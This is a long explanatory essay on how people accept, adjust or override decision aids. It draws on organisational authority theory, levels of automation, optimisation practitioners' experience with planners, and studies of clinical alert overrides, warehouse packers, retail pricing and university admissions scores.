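# Whether people accept machines' answers, and how to divide decisions between them

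## What it means to accept a machine's answer

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a score, forecast, plan or recommendation for a decision that person makes. Courts use decision aids to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial, hospitals to flag patients whose condition may be getting worse, and companies to forecast sales. By the early 1950s, psychologists working on air traffic control were studying how to divide such work between people and machines. Economists, lawyers and computer scientists have since studied parts of the problem.

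On Monday morning, a scheduling program at a tyre factory might give a production planner a plan for the week. The plan sets out which machine runs which job, in what order, and when each job should finish. The program computes it from the machines available, the sequence of machines each type of tyre needs, the flow of materials, the due dates, the staff on shift, and the demand, which includes both firm orders and production for stock.

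She can accept the plan, which here means carrying out the machine's recommendation unchanged. She can adjust it by changing part of it and keeping the rest, for example by moving one job from Wednesday to Tuesday. She can override it by deciding against the recommendation and making her own plan instead. Or she can ignore it and build the week in her own spreadsheet, as she did before the program arrived, so that the recommendation plays no part in her decision.

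Accepting, adjusting, overriding and ignoring a machine's plan can be hard to tell apart. A planner who moves forty of fifty jobs has nominally adjusted the schedule, but someone comparing the two plans might well call it an override. Ignoring a plan leaves much the same record as overriding it, and a planner who never opened the file but happened to arrive at the same schedule would appear in the records as having accepted it.

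In *An empirical investigation of the neglect of MRP information by production planners*, Fransoo and Wiers measured acceptance directly by comparing the decisions planners made with those the MRP system had proposed. (MRP, or material requirements planning, is software that works out what a factory must make or buy, and when.) The system's model represented the factory adequately, which matters because a poor model would be enough to explain why planners departed from it. This kind of comparison can yield an override rate, the share of recommendations that people decide against, but the rate does not show whether they were right to do so.

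The factory's records look the same whether the planner moves a job because of private information or because of algorithm aversion. Private information means relevant facts that she has and the machine does not, such as a supplier's call to say that the rubber will come on Thursday. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs at least as well. She shows it if she moves the job because she trusts her own judgement over any program's, even when the program schedules at least as well as she does.

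### Formal and real authority

The planner has decision authority, the right to settle what the factory does, but she may not be the one who in fact settles it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) draws this distinction for firms. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. In the paper's example, shareholders have limited control over the board of directors, the board may be under the sway of the top executives, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

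Their model shows how the two come apart without anyone breaking a rule. A principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) must choose one project from several that look alike until somebody investigates. At least one of them is bad enough that picking blindly is worse than doing nothing. The principal spends effort on learning about the projects and succeeds with probability *E*; the agent succeeds with probability *e*. A principal who has formal authority and knows the facts picks the project she likes best, which is worth *B* to her. If only the agent knows the facts, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth α*B* to her on average, where α lies above zero and at most at one and measures how far their interests coincide. If neither knows, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is then

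*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is what it costs her to inform herself. The middle term covers the cases in which real authority has passed to the agent. The principal may still overrule him there, but she has nothing better to put in the proposal's place, and because α is above zero the proposal beats inaction. So she approves it. Given what she knows, she is right to.

In an example with invented figures, the planner is the principal. She has time to check one schedule in ten properly (*E* = 0.1), and the program always has a schedule to offer (*e* = 1). She signs the plan every week, but in nine weeks out of ten she has not examined it. If α is 0.9, she still gets 91 per cent of the value of always having her best plan, not counting the effort of checking. If α is 0.5, she gets 55 per cent. Losing real authority therefore need not do her much harm. How much she loses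 depends on how well the machine's aims match hers, and a planner who checks one plan in ten may be unable to judge how close that match is.

Aghion and Tirole were writing about people on both sides, and only part of their theory applies to machines. Much of it concerns initiative, because an agent investigates harder when his boss cannot overrule him. A scheduling program does not try harder when it is given a free hand. It also has no career to advance, so the gap between *B* and α*B* comes from whatever its designers left out of its goal. The argument about information still applies, as do two of the conditions under which Aghion and Tirole expect a principal to lose control. One is overload, since a principal with too many matters under her formal authority has little time to learn about any of them. The other is urgency. They note that company directors and outside members of a thesis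 jury usually have to approve what is in front of them if they waited for the documents before getting involved. A planner who receives the schedule ten minutes before the shift starts is in the same position.

*Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column in The Straits Times, reports that Amazon has reportedly told its junior and mid-level software engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI assistance. The rule gives the senior engineers formal authority, but their real authority depends on how many changes each of them receives in a day and how long a change takes to read. The column also describes military software that shortens the time between finding a target and striking it from hours to minutes or even seconds, while the final decision formally stays with a person.

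The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which automation gave operators very high levels of responsibility and very little to do. Responsibility tends to stay with whoever holds formal authority, even when they have little to do. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) calls the shift from active controller to passive monitor a potentially problematic design choice, especially where society still holds the monitor responsible for what the system does.

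The distinction also shows that the phrase "human oversight" is ambiguous. It means an arrangement in which a person can check, change or stop what a machine decides, but "can" may mean only that the rules permit this, or that the person has the time, knowledge and means to do it. An organisation can meet the first sense by adding an approval button.

### From Fitts's list to levels of automation

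Between a machine that merely helps and a machine that decides there are several arrangements, and it helps to put them in order of how much authority the machine has:

- The machine informs. The program shows the planner stock levels and late orders, and she draws up the schedule.
- The machine recommends. The program proposes a schedule, and nothing happens until she approves it.
- The machine acts unless vetoed. The schedule goes to the shop floor at noon unless she stops it.
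- The machine acts alone. The schedule goes to the shop floor at once, and she may or may not hear of it afterwards.

The difference between a recommendation and a veto is easy to underrate, because the planner has the same program and the same right to refuse its schedule in both cases. But under a recommendation the schedule takes effect only if she approves it, while under a veto it takes effect unless she refuses it. This matters little if she has time to read every plan, but it matters a great deal if she reads one in ten. An organisation can also mix arrangements through deferral, a rule by which the machine passes some cases to a person and decides the rest.

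Systematic attempts to divide this kind of work go back to Paul Fitts, an American psychologist who edited a 1951 report on the future of air navigation and traffic control. De Winter and Dodou (2011) reproduce the report's list of eleven statements in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. According to the list, people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, performing repetitive tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including computation), and doing many things at once. A designer who followed the list literally would automate whatever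 machines do better and leave the rest to people. Later writers called it MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

Fitts and his co-authors were more careful than that reading suggests. They warned that nobody could foresee what machines might later do, and machine learning has since weakened the case for reserving inductive reasoning for people. They also set out four roles for people in the system: fully automatic control, automatic control with human monitoring, semi-automatic control in which people perform the critical functions, and primary control by people, with equipment supplying data and displays. These roles are already ordered by authority, but they get less attention than the list of what people and machines each do better.

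*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) made the ordering finer, with a scale of ten levels. It examined how an operator's control of remote underwater vehicles and manipulator arms depends on the degree of automation. At the lowest level, the person decides unaided. Further up, the computer sets out options, then suggests one, then carries it out if the person approves, then carries it out unless the person intervenes. At the highest level, the computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the person.

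A single scale still treats "the decision" as one thing. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits it into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Designers can automate each to a different degree. The tyre factory might collect its stock data with no human involvement, forecast demand mostly by machine, leave the choice of schedule to the planner, and send the chosen schedule to the machines automatically. A single rating from one to ten would hide these differences.

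### The objection to lists

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject the approach of asking who does what. A list of strengths rests on the assumption that a machine can take over one part of a job without changing the person's part. They argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They would instead ask how to make people and machines get along.

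When the planner built each schedule herself, she knew why every job stood where it did. After two years of approving schedules she may know much less, and she needs that knowledge to override them. A designer who kept her in place for her judgement could therefore weaken it. Collins (2017), in *Getting the right human-machine mix*, quotes a related complaint from the design writer Don Norman that when designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people, the rest is often long stretches of monitoring, which people do badly.

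The comparison itself has also drawn criticism. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) describes Fitts's field as aiming from the beginning to make people perform more reliably, like the machines beside them, through training, design and automation. Earlier critics had drawn a paradox from the same idea, as de Winter and Dodou recount. If someone can describe a human function exactly enough to compare it with a machine's, then someone can build a machine to perform it, which leaves nothing in the human column of the list.

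De Winter and Dodou defend Fitts on two grounds. First, he had already noted that a pilot who leans on the autopilot may lose some skill in manual control, and had urged great caution in assuming that people can take over when a complex machine breaks down, so he did not have the blind spot attributed to him. Second, advice to make people and machines cooperate does not tell an engineer whether to automate a given function. The second point seems stronger, although Fitts later called his list trivial and somewhat misleading, which makes the list itself harder to defend. Dekker and Woods have a good case against dividing the work once and for all from a table of strengths, but the factory still has to decide whether the schedule goes out without a signature. Parasuraman and colleagues partly satisfy both sides, since they accept that automation changes human activity and judge a design primarily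 by its effect on human performance.

### When the machine is right and when it is wrong

Nothing so far depends on whether the planner's choices are good. To judge them, we need to know both what she did and whether the machine's answer was right.

| | Person accepts | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine right** | Correct acceptance | Mistaken override |
| **Machine wrong** | Accepted error | Correct override |

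An override rate adds together the two cells on the right, so a planner who catches every bad schedule can have the same rate as one who rejects only good ones. Two familiar biases each explain only some of the cases in a cell. Automation bias, which means following a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, produces accepted errors, but it doesn't explain those that nobody could have spotted. Algorithm aversion produces mistaken overrides, but so does misreading a supplier's message.

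The table simplifies the cases. It has no separate cell for adjustment, because the planner may keep the sound part of a schedule and make another part worse, or spoil the sound part and improve the rest. An override counts as correct if the machine's plan was wrong, even if the planner's replacement is worse. Judging whether an answer was right also requires a standard. A forecast can be checked against the sales figures, but the factory runs only one schedule in a given week, so nobody observes how the other would have gone.

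Three questions about machines' answers are easily confused. The first is whether people accept them, and records of what the machine proposed and what people did can go a long way towards answering it. The second is whether people are right to accept or refuse them, which requires data on outcomes as well. This question also bears on complementarity, the case in which person and machine together do better than either alone. The third is who should decide, which depends on how much harm each kind of error does, how much time is available and who must answer for the result. Practitioners who build decision software tend to start with the first question, and they report that people seldom accept a machine's answer without changing it. That could be true whether a planner's changes help the factory every week or lose it money.

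## Why practitioners find that a model's answer is seldom used unchanged

Most of the practitioners who report this build optimisation models. In the tyre factory, such a model would contain the choices open to the planner, an objective such as profit or punctual delivery, and constraints, the limits any plan must respect. A program called a solver then searches for the plan that best meets the objective within those constraints. People change that plan even when it is the best one possible under the model.

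Their explanation comes in pieces, from several decades of writing. Put together, it runs like this:

1. A model solves the problem as somebody wrote it down.
2. The decision as the planner faces it has aims, limits and promises that nobody wrote down.
3. The planner, not the model, answers for the result.
4. So she takes the model's answer only in part, keeping what fits the decision she faces and changing the rest.

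A model solves only the problem it contains, almost by definition, and few would dispute that planners are responsible for their plans. The claim about unwritten aims, limits and promises needs evidence. The conclusion also assumes, though practitioners rarely say so, that the planner can tell which parts of the answer are affected by what the model leaves out. If she can't, she may reject the whole plan, or approve it and hope the omissions don't matter.

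### Little's protest and Geoffrion's "why"

*Models and Managers* (1970), by the management scientist John Little, opens with the sentence "The big problem with management science models is that managers practically never use them." Little had spent the 1960s building marketing models inside large companies. Little (2004), in *Comments on "Models and Managers"*, called the earlier work a protest paper and listed the obstacles he had seen. Many published models left out the variables that managers could control, and good data for estimating parameters were even harder to find. Most models were incomplete on critical issues, often because nobody had measured those issues credibly. Managers also did not understand the models and fell back on very simple mental models, often considering one variable at a time.

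The objection that models omit variables and phenomena is an early version of the claim that the written problem doesn't fully capture the real one. Managers could also reject a model, even a complete one, because they don't understand it.

Little's remedy was a "decision calculus", a set of model-based procedures for processing data and judgements to help a manager decide. He wanted it to be simple, robust (hard to get absurd answers from), easy to control, adaptive, complete on important issues and easy to communicate with. Because simplicity conflicts with completeness, Little left out what was unimportant and let the manager estimate important effects for which there was no data. A manager who estimates how sales respond to advertising puts some of her unwritten knowledge into the model. Otherwise, she could use that knowledge only to correct the model's output.

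Experiments have had mixed results on whether including managers' estimates in a model helps. Little cites two field experiments, by Edelman (1965) and by Fudge and Lodish (1977), and a laboratory study by McIntyre (1980), in which people made better decisions with such models. In two sets of laboratory experiments by Chakravarti, Mitchell and Staelin (1981), people who used such a model made worse decisions on average. A manager's estimate can be wrong, and once it is in the model it affects every plan the model produces.

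Geoffrion (1976) argued in *The Purpose of Mathematical Programming Is Insight, Not Numbers* that even managers who understand models well have reason to be cautious about their answers. Few, if any, applications of mathematical programming (an older name for optimisation) lead to one perfect model whose solution a manager can act on directly. More often there is a family of imperfect models with different assumptions, objectives and estimates. To act sensibly, the manager has to know how the answer changes across the family, which requires knowing why a plan came out best, but a solver gives only the plan. Geoffrion expected managers without an intuitive explanation to go back to intuition. Gilboa, Rouziou and Sibony (2018) think that giving up decision theory altogether is unwarranted, but they describe much the same reaction to it among executives, who often find it frustrating and useless.

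Geoffrion's example was a manufacturer with a single plant in California, which had to choose warehouses from about 65 possible sites to serve some 130 customer zones. The full model had more than 1,400 yes-or-no variables. Beside it he set a model small enough to solve by hand, with identical warehouses and demand spread evenly over the country. In that small model, the cost that depends on the number of warehouses *n* has two parts:

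*C*(*n*) = *fn* + *k*/√*n*.

Here *f* is the fixed cost of one warehouse, and *k* combines the demand, the freight rate and the area to cover. Each extra warehouse adds a fixed cost and shortens the deliveries. The minimum lies at *n*\* = (*k*/2*f*)^(2/3), where freight makes up two-thirds of this cost and fixed costs one-third. If *x* stands for *n*/*n*\*, the cost relative to the minimum is

(*x* + 2/√*x*)/3.

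This comes to 1.012 with a fifth fewer warehouses than the optimum (*x* = 0.8) and 1.013 with a quarter more (*x* = 1.25). Geoffrion found that, on the manufacturer's data, any number of warehouses between about 33 and 51 kept these costs within 1 per cent of the minimum.

The small model was a poor guide to the best number of warehouses, which it put at about 41 when the full model's answer was 24, but it was better at predicting changes. In one test with outbound freight rates 13 per cent higher, it predicted a move from 26 warehouses to 28.2, and the full model gave 28. The flat bottom of the cost curve matters most for the practitioners' argument, because if many plans cost nearly the same on paper, a manager who prefers one for a reason outside the model gives up very little by choosing it.

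### Plans that jump and limits that bend

A flat curve also makes plans unstable. Suppose the tyre factory's best schedule is worth £100,000 and a quite different one is worth £99,900. A small rise in the price of one material cuts the value of the first by £200 but doesn't affect the second. The solver then switches to the second schedule, moving forty jobs to gain £100.

Brown and Rosenthal, who worked at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, drew on hundreds of projects for government and business in *Optimization Tradecraft* (2008). They write that optimisation has earned its reputation for turning small changes in input into "breathtaking changes in advice", and they treat this as one of the surest ways to lose a sponsor, the executive for whom the analyst builds the model. A model that takes no account of its earlier plan can recommend something completely and needlessly different.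 By then the planner may have promised delivery dates and arranged shifts around the old schedule. Unless someone has put those commitments into the model, the solver applies no penalty for breaking them.

Their remedy is persistence. The analyst feeds the published plan back in as an input and limits how far the new one may depart from it. For yes-or-no decisions, a simple limit counts the differences:

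Σ|*yᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ *K*,

where *xᵢ* is 1 if the old plan included option *i* and 0 if it did not, *yᵢ* is the same for the new plan, and *K* is the number of changes the planner will put up with. Other rules hold the use of a resource within 2 per cent of the old plan, or allow one change only if another goes with it. Persistence can also preserve a plan that deserves to go. The planner can see what it costs her by asking for the best plan with and without the limit and comparing the two.

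Sponsors also lose patience with constraints that turn out to be negotiable. Guidance from senior executives often reaches the modeller as orders, which the modeller writes in as constraints. Brown and Rosenthal say that taking these orders literally inevitably produces an infeasible model, one that no plan can satisfy. They suggest first finding out how much of each aim the organisation could achieve if it pursued only that aim, and then asking for, say, 90 per cent of that. Executives often revise their requests once they learn what is possible.

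An elastic constraint goes further, since it allows a plan to break a limit at a stated penalty for each unit of violation. The penalty caps how much the plan can lose elsewhere to stay within the limit. Brown and Rosenthal hold that "there is no such thing as an infinitely valuable constraint", because a manager can often phone a supplier or a superior and get one relaxed. Elastic constraints work well for delivery dates and purchase volumes, but less well for a safety limit on a press, because the solver would exceed that limit whenever the extra profit outweighed the penalty.

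### A minimum of 600, a cap of 40 per cent and a plant of 1,000

In *The Fifth Column*, DeJans (2026) shows several of these techniques at work in one company. He joined one of the world's largest manufacturers as a practitioner of operations research, the use of mathematical models to guide decisions. Dozens of planners sent their own spreadsheets to a coordinator, who reconciled them by hand, and a planning cycle took weeks. DeJans had a first prototype within a few weeks, and it solved in a minute or two. Persuading the organisation to act on its plans took much longer.

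The planners accepted the model on condition that it followed every existing rule. In one meeting, a product-line planner said that the plant needed to make at least 600 units of a popular product. A manufacturing planner added that no product could take more than 40 per cent of the plant's output, and a capacity planner noted that the plant could make at most 1,000 units. Forty per cent of 1,000 is 400, so no plan could meet all three demands, and the solver reported that the problem was infeasible. If the planners had been using spreadsheets, somebody would have adjusted a forecast or pressed a supplier, and the contradiction would never have come up.

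DeJans then had the solver isolate the conflict. Many commercial solvers can find a minimal set of conflicting constraints, meaning that removing any one of them allows the rest to hold together. One simple method removes each constraint in turn. If the remaining ones still conflict, the constraint stays out; otherwise it is part of the conflict and goes back in. Here this left only the 600-unit minimum, the 40 per cent cap and the 1,000-unit capacity. Because a program had identified them, nobody had to accuse a colleague of being unreasonable. The product-line planner eventually said that the minimum might be flexible if some customer commitments could move to the following month.

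Naming the conflict does not settle which limit should give way. For that, DeJans put prices on the limits that planners wanted to protect. The plan may violate limit *i* by an amount *sᵢ*, at a penalty *pᵢ* for each unit of violation, and the solver maximises

profit − Σ *pᵢsᵢ*.

The table applies this to the plant's three limits, with invented prices:

| Limit | Breach needed if the other two hold | Price *p* | Penalty *p* × *s* |
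|---|---|---|---|
| At least 600 units of the product | 200 units short | $40 per unit | $8,000 |
| At most 40% of output | 20 percentage points over | $1,000 per point | $20,000 |
| At most 1,000 units in all | 500 units over | $100 per unit | $50,000 |

At these prices, and leaving aside differences in profit between the plans, the solver would run the product 200 units short.

"Price" here can mean two different numbers. One is *p*, which the planner chooses to express how much she thinks a breach matters. The other, which the solver's results can show, is how much more profit the company would make if the limit were looser. The plan breaches a limit when the extra profit per unit is greater than *p*. A planner determined to protect her limit can set *p* so high that a breach is never profitable, and still find out what the limit costs by running the model without it. Running the model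 without a limit showed a procurement manager at the firm that a minimum purchase volume negotiated three years earlier was costing hundreds of thousands of dollars in every planning cycle, and the manager dropped the minimum the same afternoon.

Once the limits no longer conflicted, the solver produced an optimal plan, but the planners still hesitated. One pointed to an awkward changeover between products. Another noticed that the plan relied on an unreliable supplier to increase deliveries smoothly. A third would have had to disappoint a sales director who had been promised particular volumes. DeJans therefore set the model to return several plans within a small tolerance of the best. The third-best plan cost 0.3 per cent of margin and avoided the awkward changeover. Planners chose plans they believed the factories could carry out, even if those plans made less profit.

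The menu works because the planner only has to judge whether avoiding this bad changeover is worth 0.3 per cent of the margin, which would be $30,000 on a margin of $10 million. She does not have to state what a bad changeover costs. The plans must differ in ways she cares about, because ten near-copies of the optimum would not help her. Brown and Rosenthal describe how to require a minimum number of differences between one alternative and the next.

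Some of the planners' changes followed a pattern. When the model maximised only profit, its plans swung production from month to month, and planners had always smoothed such swings by hand. DeJans added smoothing as a second objective. The solver first maximised profit, then picked the plan with the smallest swings among those close to the maximum. Adjustments that people make every month for the same reason can be built into the model, but one-off reasons, such as a favour owed to a supplier, are harder to include.

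DeJans attributes the earlier resistance to accountability. Planners had to answer for a plan long after the solver had finished, and they could say little in defense of a single plan that they had to take on trust. He reports that over two years the new system freed capacity for more than 40,000 additional finished units a year and improved profit by nearly $400 million. Planning cycles fell from weeks to hours.

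### What people notice only when they see a plan

Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025), in *It Was a Magical Box*, interviewed 15 people who develop optimisation models, in fields from healthcare to defence. An analyst with more than a decade's experience in transportation told them that "99% of the time, something was not included in the model" from the customer's point of view. Customers would look at a plan and tell him he couldn't do that, and he would reply that they had never told him so. The 99% is a figure of speech rather than a count, but others described the same sequence. A software engineer working in education said that showing people a proposed solution was the best way to get them to examine it critically and ask whether it would work for them.

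Customers may leave a requirement unstated because they don't think of it until a plan breaks it. A longer questionnaire at the start would then miss the requirement, but a first plan that people send back may help reveal it. The interviewees described their projects as cycles of proposing, collecting objections and reformulating. Some apparent rejections are therefore steps in building the model, and it would be misleading to count them the same way as a planner's overrides of a finished system.

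Interviewees also described data that were messy, incomplete or spread over old systems. If the stock figures are wrong, a planner has good reason to alter a schedule even if the model contains every limit she cares about. Interviewees also said that models had to run inside software the client already used. One consultant said that a client sometimes thinks it needs optimisation when it needs to change a business process.

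Lawless and colleagues interviewed a narrow group. All 15 participants were model developers, six were doctoral students, and six came through the researchers' personal connections. The researchers did not interview the managers and planners who received the plans, so the study has only the developers' accounts of what those people thought.

Aydın, Birbil and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Optimization*, focus on what a person needs to defend a plan. They see an "explanatory deficit", a gap between what a model can compute and what people need to trust its recommendations, contest them or act on them. Analysts have long been able to extract shadow prices, which show how much the objective would improve if a limit were one unit looser. These are useful to an analyst but of little help to a nurse who wants to know why she has the night shift.

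People need to know different things about a model's answer depending on their role. The model's owner wants to check that it represents the business correctly. An operator, such as a dispatcher, wants to know whether a route will fail if traffic rises by 15 per cent. The driver who receives the route wants to know why it went to him and what could change it, and a regulator wants evidence that the plan followed the rules. For example, a driver who expects route A and gets route B without a reason may conclude that the system ignores his experience. Telling him "Route A has road construction today" would be enough, without explaining the mathematics.

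This strengthens the argument about accountability. A scheduler who moves an operation has to tell a patient and a surgeon why, and "the solver found it optimal" will satisfy neither. But Aydın and colleagues are arguing for a research programme, and they present no new measurements of how often explanations change what people do. They also accept that an explanation can backfire, for instance by overwhelming the recipient or confirming what that person already believed. They add that dispatchers who lack confidence in a route may override it and make it worse.

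### How far the practitioners' accounts can be trusted

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people describing their own projects. Brown and Rosenthal acknowledge that their experience may be skewed towards failures, because colleagues and former students tend to call them when something has gone wrong. They also note that talks given for the Edelman award, a prize for applied work in their field, have the opposite bias, since they present impressive results and rarely discuss the failures along the way.

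DeJans is reporting a success, and he now works for Gurobi Optimization, which sells a solver. He does not name the manufacturer, so outsiders cannot easily check his figures. He also offers no comparison with plants that kept the old process, so changes in demand or prices could account for part of the gain. His main lesson, that clever algorithms were not what mattered, is not the obvious sales pitch for a solver company, although commercial solvers do offer the features he credits. Readers can check the conflict between 600 units, 40 per cent and 1,000 units by arithmetic, but they have to take his word for the $400 million.

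The argument also applies less widely than its wording suggests. Marshall Fisher, who built models for logistics and retailing, told Little that companies use models in two ways. Some models run overnight without human involvement, planning delivery routes or setting the stock levels at which shops reorder millions of items. These must be very accurate and go through a period of validation before they can run as black boxes. Others support a manager who directs them, and in Fisher's experience a simple, transparent model always works better there than a complex one. Most of his failures came from giving managers sophisticated black boxes. Little adds that managers constantly use figures such as price elasticities (how strongly sales respond to price) and call them data, although they come from statistical models embedded in commercial databases. So people accept large amounts of model output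 unchanged when the decisions are small and repetitive or when nobody notices that a model is involved. The practitioners' report holds best for a few large plans that somebody has to sign.

Even there, a rejected plan doesn't show that the person who rejected it was right. DeJans observes that people in large organisations reject a model indirectly, by saying that it fails to capture their situation and adding constraints until its answer agrees with theirs. If he is right, a complaint about a missing constraint is weak evidence that the constraint is real. He once watched a supply planner spend 45 minutes honouring a supplier minimum that had expired two quarters earlier, because the planner had been caught out before and did not want it to happen again. The model lacked the planner's information, as the argument predicts, but that information was out of date.

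Accountability can push in the same direction. At DeJans's manufacturer, a product-line planner would have to explain any shortfall against the volumes the sales team had promised. If nobody asks her to explain profit the company never made, padding the plan is the safe choice. DeJans says the old process had been absorbing those 40,000 units a year into safety margins, so by his account human caution had been expensive. A planner who answers for the result has a reason to alter the machine's plan, but that reason may concern only the part of the result she is blamed for.

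None of these practitioners compares the results of the altered plans with what the original plans would have achieved.

### When the model can read the contract

In 2004, Little imagined a system he called SuperGoogle. A manager would type in a scenario, such as the launch of a medical device in Europe, along with what she knew and wanted to assume. The system would search the web and the company's databases, suggest options she had not considered, and let her redirect its work along the way. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, have made much of this feasible. DeJans's team added a plain-language interface to its planning model so that planners could ask "what if" questions. He calls it valuable but leaves a fuller account to later work.

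The claim that a model solves only what somebody wrote down is somewhat weaker now that systems can use far more kinds of written material. A system with access to the supply contracts could have flagged the expired minimum before anyone spent 45 minutes on it. It could also read the emails in which a sales director received a promise. Lawless and colleagues suggest that a language model could turn a vague wish, for one figure to go up or another to go down, into concrete options for the customer to choose from. If people discover their requirements only by looking at plans, showing them twenty plans in an afternoon should reveal more requirements than showing them two in a month.

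Other omissions would remain. The supply planners at DeJans's company tracked informal understandings with suppliers that were never written down, so no search of documents will find them. A planner might describe these if a system prompted her, but she may be less willing to put on record that she slightly skews her forecast every quarter to avoid an argument.

The planner is still responsible for the result. A clear explanation can help her justify it to the sales director, provided that the explanation is true. Lawless and colleagues warn that a language model's output can be plausible but wrong, and that people without training in optimisation often cannot check it. The consultant they interviewed feared that somebody would build a model with a language model's help, get the wrong answer and never know. Better systems should make such mistakes rarer, but a planner who understood little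 of the old model may understand no more of the new one, even if its explanations are easier to read.

Partial acceptance also looks different when people can instruct the system in plain language. A planner who dislikes Wednesday's schedule can tell the system to move the truck tyres to Tuesday, ask how that affects the late orders, and have it solve the problem again. After five rounds, she approves the schedule on the screen without editing it. The factory's records will show that she accepted the machine's plan, although almost nothing of its first proposal may remain.

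## How often people turn down machine recommendations, and why

Factory staff seldom count how often people reject a machine's answer, but hospitals can, because prescribing software logs each warning and the doctor's response. At one large referral hospital, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found 7,098 alerts that two of a patient's drugs might react badly together, among 92,272 orders. Doctors overrode 92 per cent of the alerts, and earlier studies cited in the paper found rates of 58 to 96 per cent. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports a similar range across healthcare systems, 49 to 96 per cent, with a median of 87.

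These figures are all shares of alerts. The share of orders is far lower at the first hospital, where doctors overrode the software on at most about 7 per cent of orders, assuming every alert concerned a different order. The orders that drew no alert can't be counted as acceptances, because the software had recommended nothing.

### Warnings that deserve to be ignored

A doctor can override nine alerts in ten without making a mistake if the dismissed alerts are clinically insignificant. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes an academic medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review classed 92 per cent of them as clinically insignificant, leaving about four per admission that mattered. A doctor who heeded those four and correctly dismissed the rest would have an override rate of 92 per cent.

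The centre withdrew and redesigned the system, cutting alerts by 75 per cent, to about 12 per admission. If the redesign kept the four important alerts, the perfect doctor's override rate would fall from 92 to 68 per cent, with no change in her judgement.

Some irrelevant alerts come from faulty triggers. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists a reminder to check a patient's home medicines that appears whenever a physician opens the form before the pharmacist has finished with it. An alert about suicide risk appears when the patient's general problem list includes a diagnosis such as depression, whatever the reason for the current admission.

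False alarms also affect how doctors respond to important warnings. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding alerts can become a habit, so that clinicians miss ones that could have prevented harm. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research finding that clinicians' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30 per cent with each additional alert during a visit. If the fall is proportional, a clinician who accepts 40 per cent of first alerts would accept 28 per cent of second alerts and about 14 per cent of fourth ones. An alert that is useful on its own can therefore do harm by drawing attention away from others.

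Doctors override narrower alerts less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about prescribing common anti-inflammatory painkillers to patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Prescribers overrode 37 per cent of the alerts (882 of 2,361). The rate was 4 per cent in emergency medicine and 57 per cent in rheumatology.

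Nearly all of these overrides were for patients who had taken such a drug before. Prescribers overrode 845 of 1,412 alerts (60 per cent) for those patients and, the same counts imply, 37 of 949 (4 per cent) for everyone else. A doctor whose patient has taken ibuprofen for years without trouble has a good reason to dismiss the warning, although the counts do not show how these patients had fared. If past use explains most overrides, the hospital could build it into the alert, much as DeJans built the planners' habit of smoothing production into his model.

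### Packing instructions and price cuts

An alert usually appears after the doctor has made a decision, so she has to change her own order to follow it. In a warehouse, by contrast, workers normally follow the program. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied packers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where an algorithm specifies which items go in which box and in what sequence. The packers departed from the instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages.

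Sun and colleagues give two reasons why packers departed from the algorithm's instructions. Sometimes they knew more than the algorithm and had a better solution, and sometimes they were unable or unwilling to follow a complicated packing plan exactly. The researchers trained a model to predict which packages packers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised trial, packers switched to a larger box for 23.8 per cent of the targeted packages, compared with 29.5 per cent under the old algorithm. The rate fell because the new instructions were closer to what packers would have done anyway.

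*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied managers at the clothing chain Zara during seven clearance sales in which a program recommended price cuts. Managers followed the recommendations more closely for products that were likely to run out before the end of the sale. The researchers attribute this to managers thinking more about stock and sales than about revenue, which the program aimed to increase. Managers followed the recommendations more often when Zara drew their attention to revenue. Their earlier departures need not mean that they doubted the program's competence, since they had been pursuing a somewhat different goal.

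### A score that recommends nothing

Some machines give a score without recommending a decision, so there is no recommendation to turn down, but an experiment can still measure how much the score affects people's decisions. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran such an experiment during the 2022 admissions round at a selective American university. Two models of similar accuracy scored each of 19,545 applications from 1 to 10 for predicted chance of admission. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, without knowing which model had produced it. The "uncertainty" in the title is the disagreement between the models, which the officers never saw.

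The two models' scores differed for 73 per cent of applicants. For these applicants, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.21).

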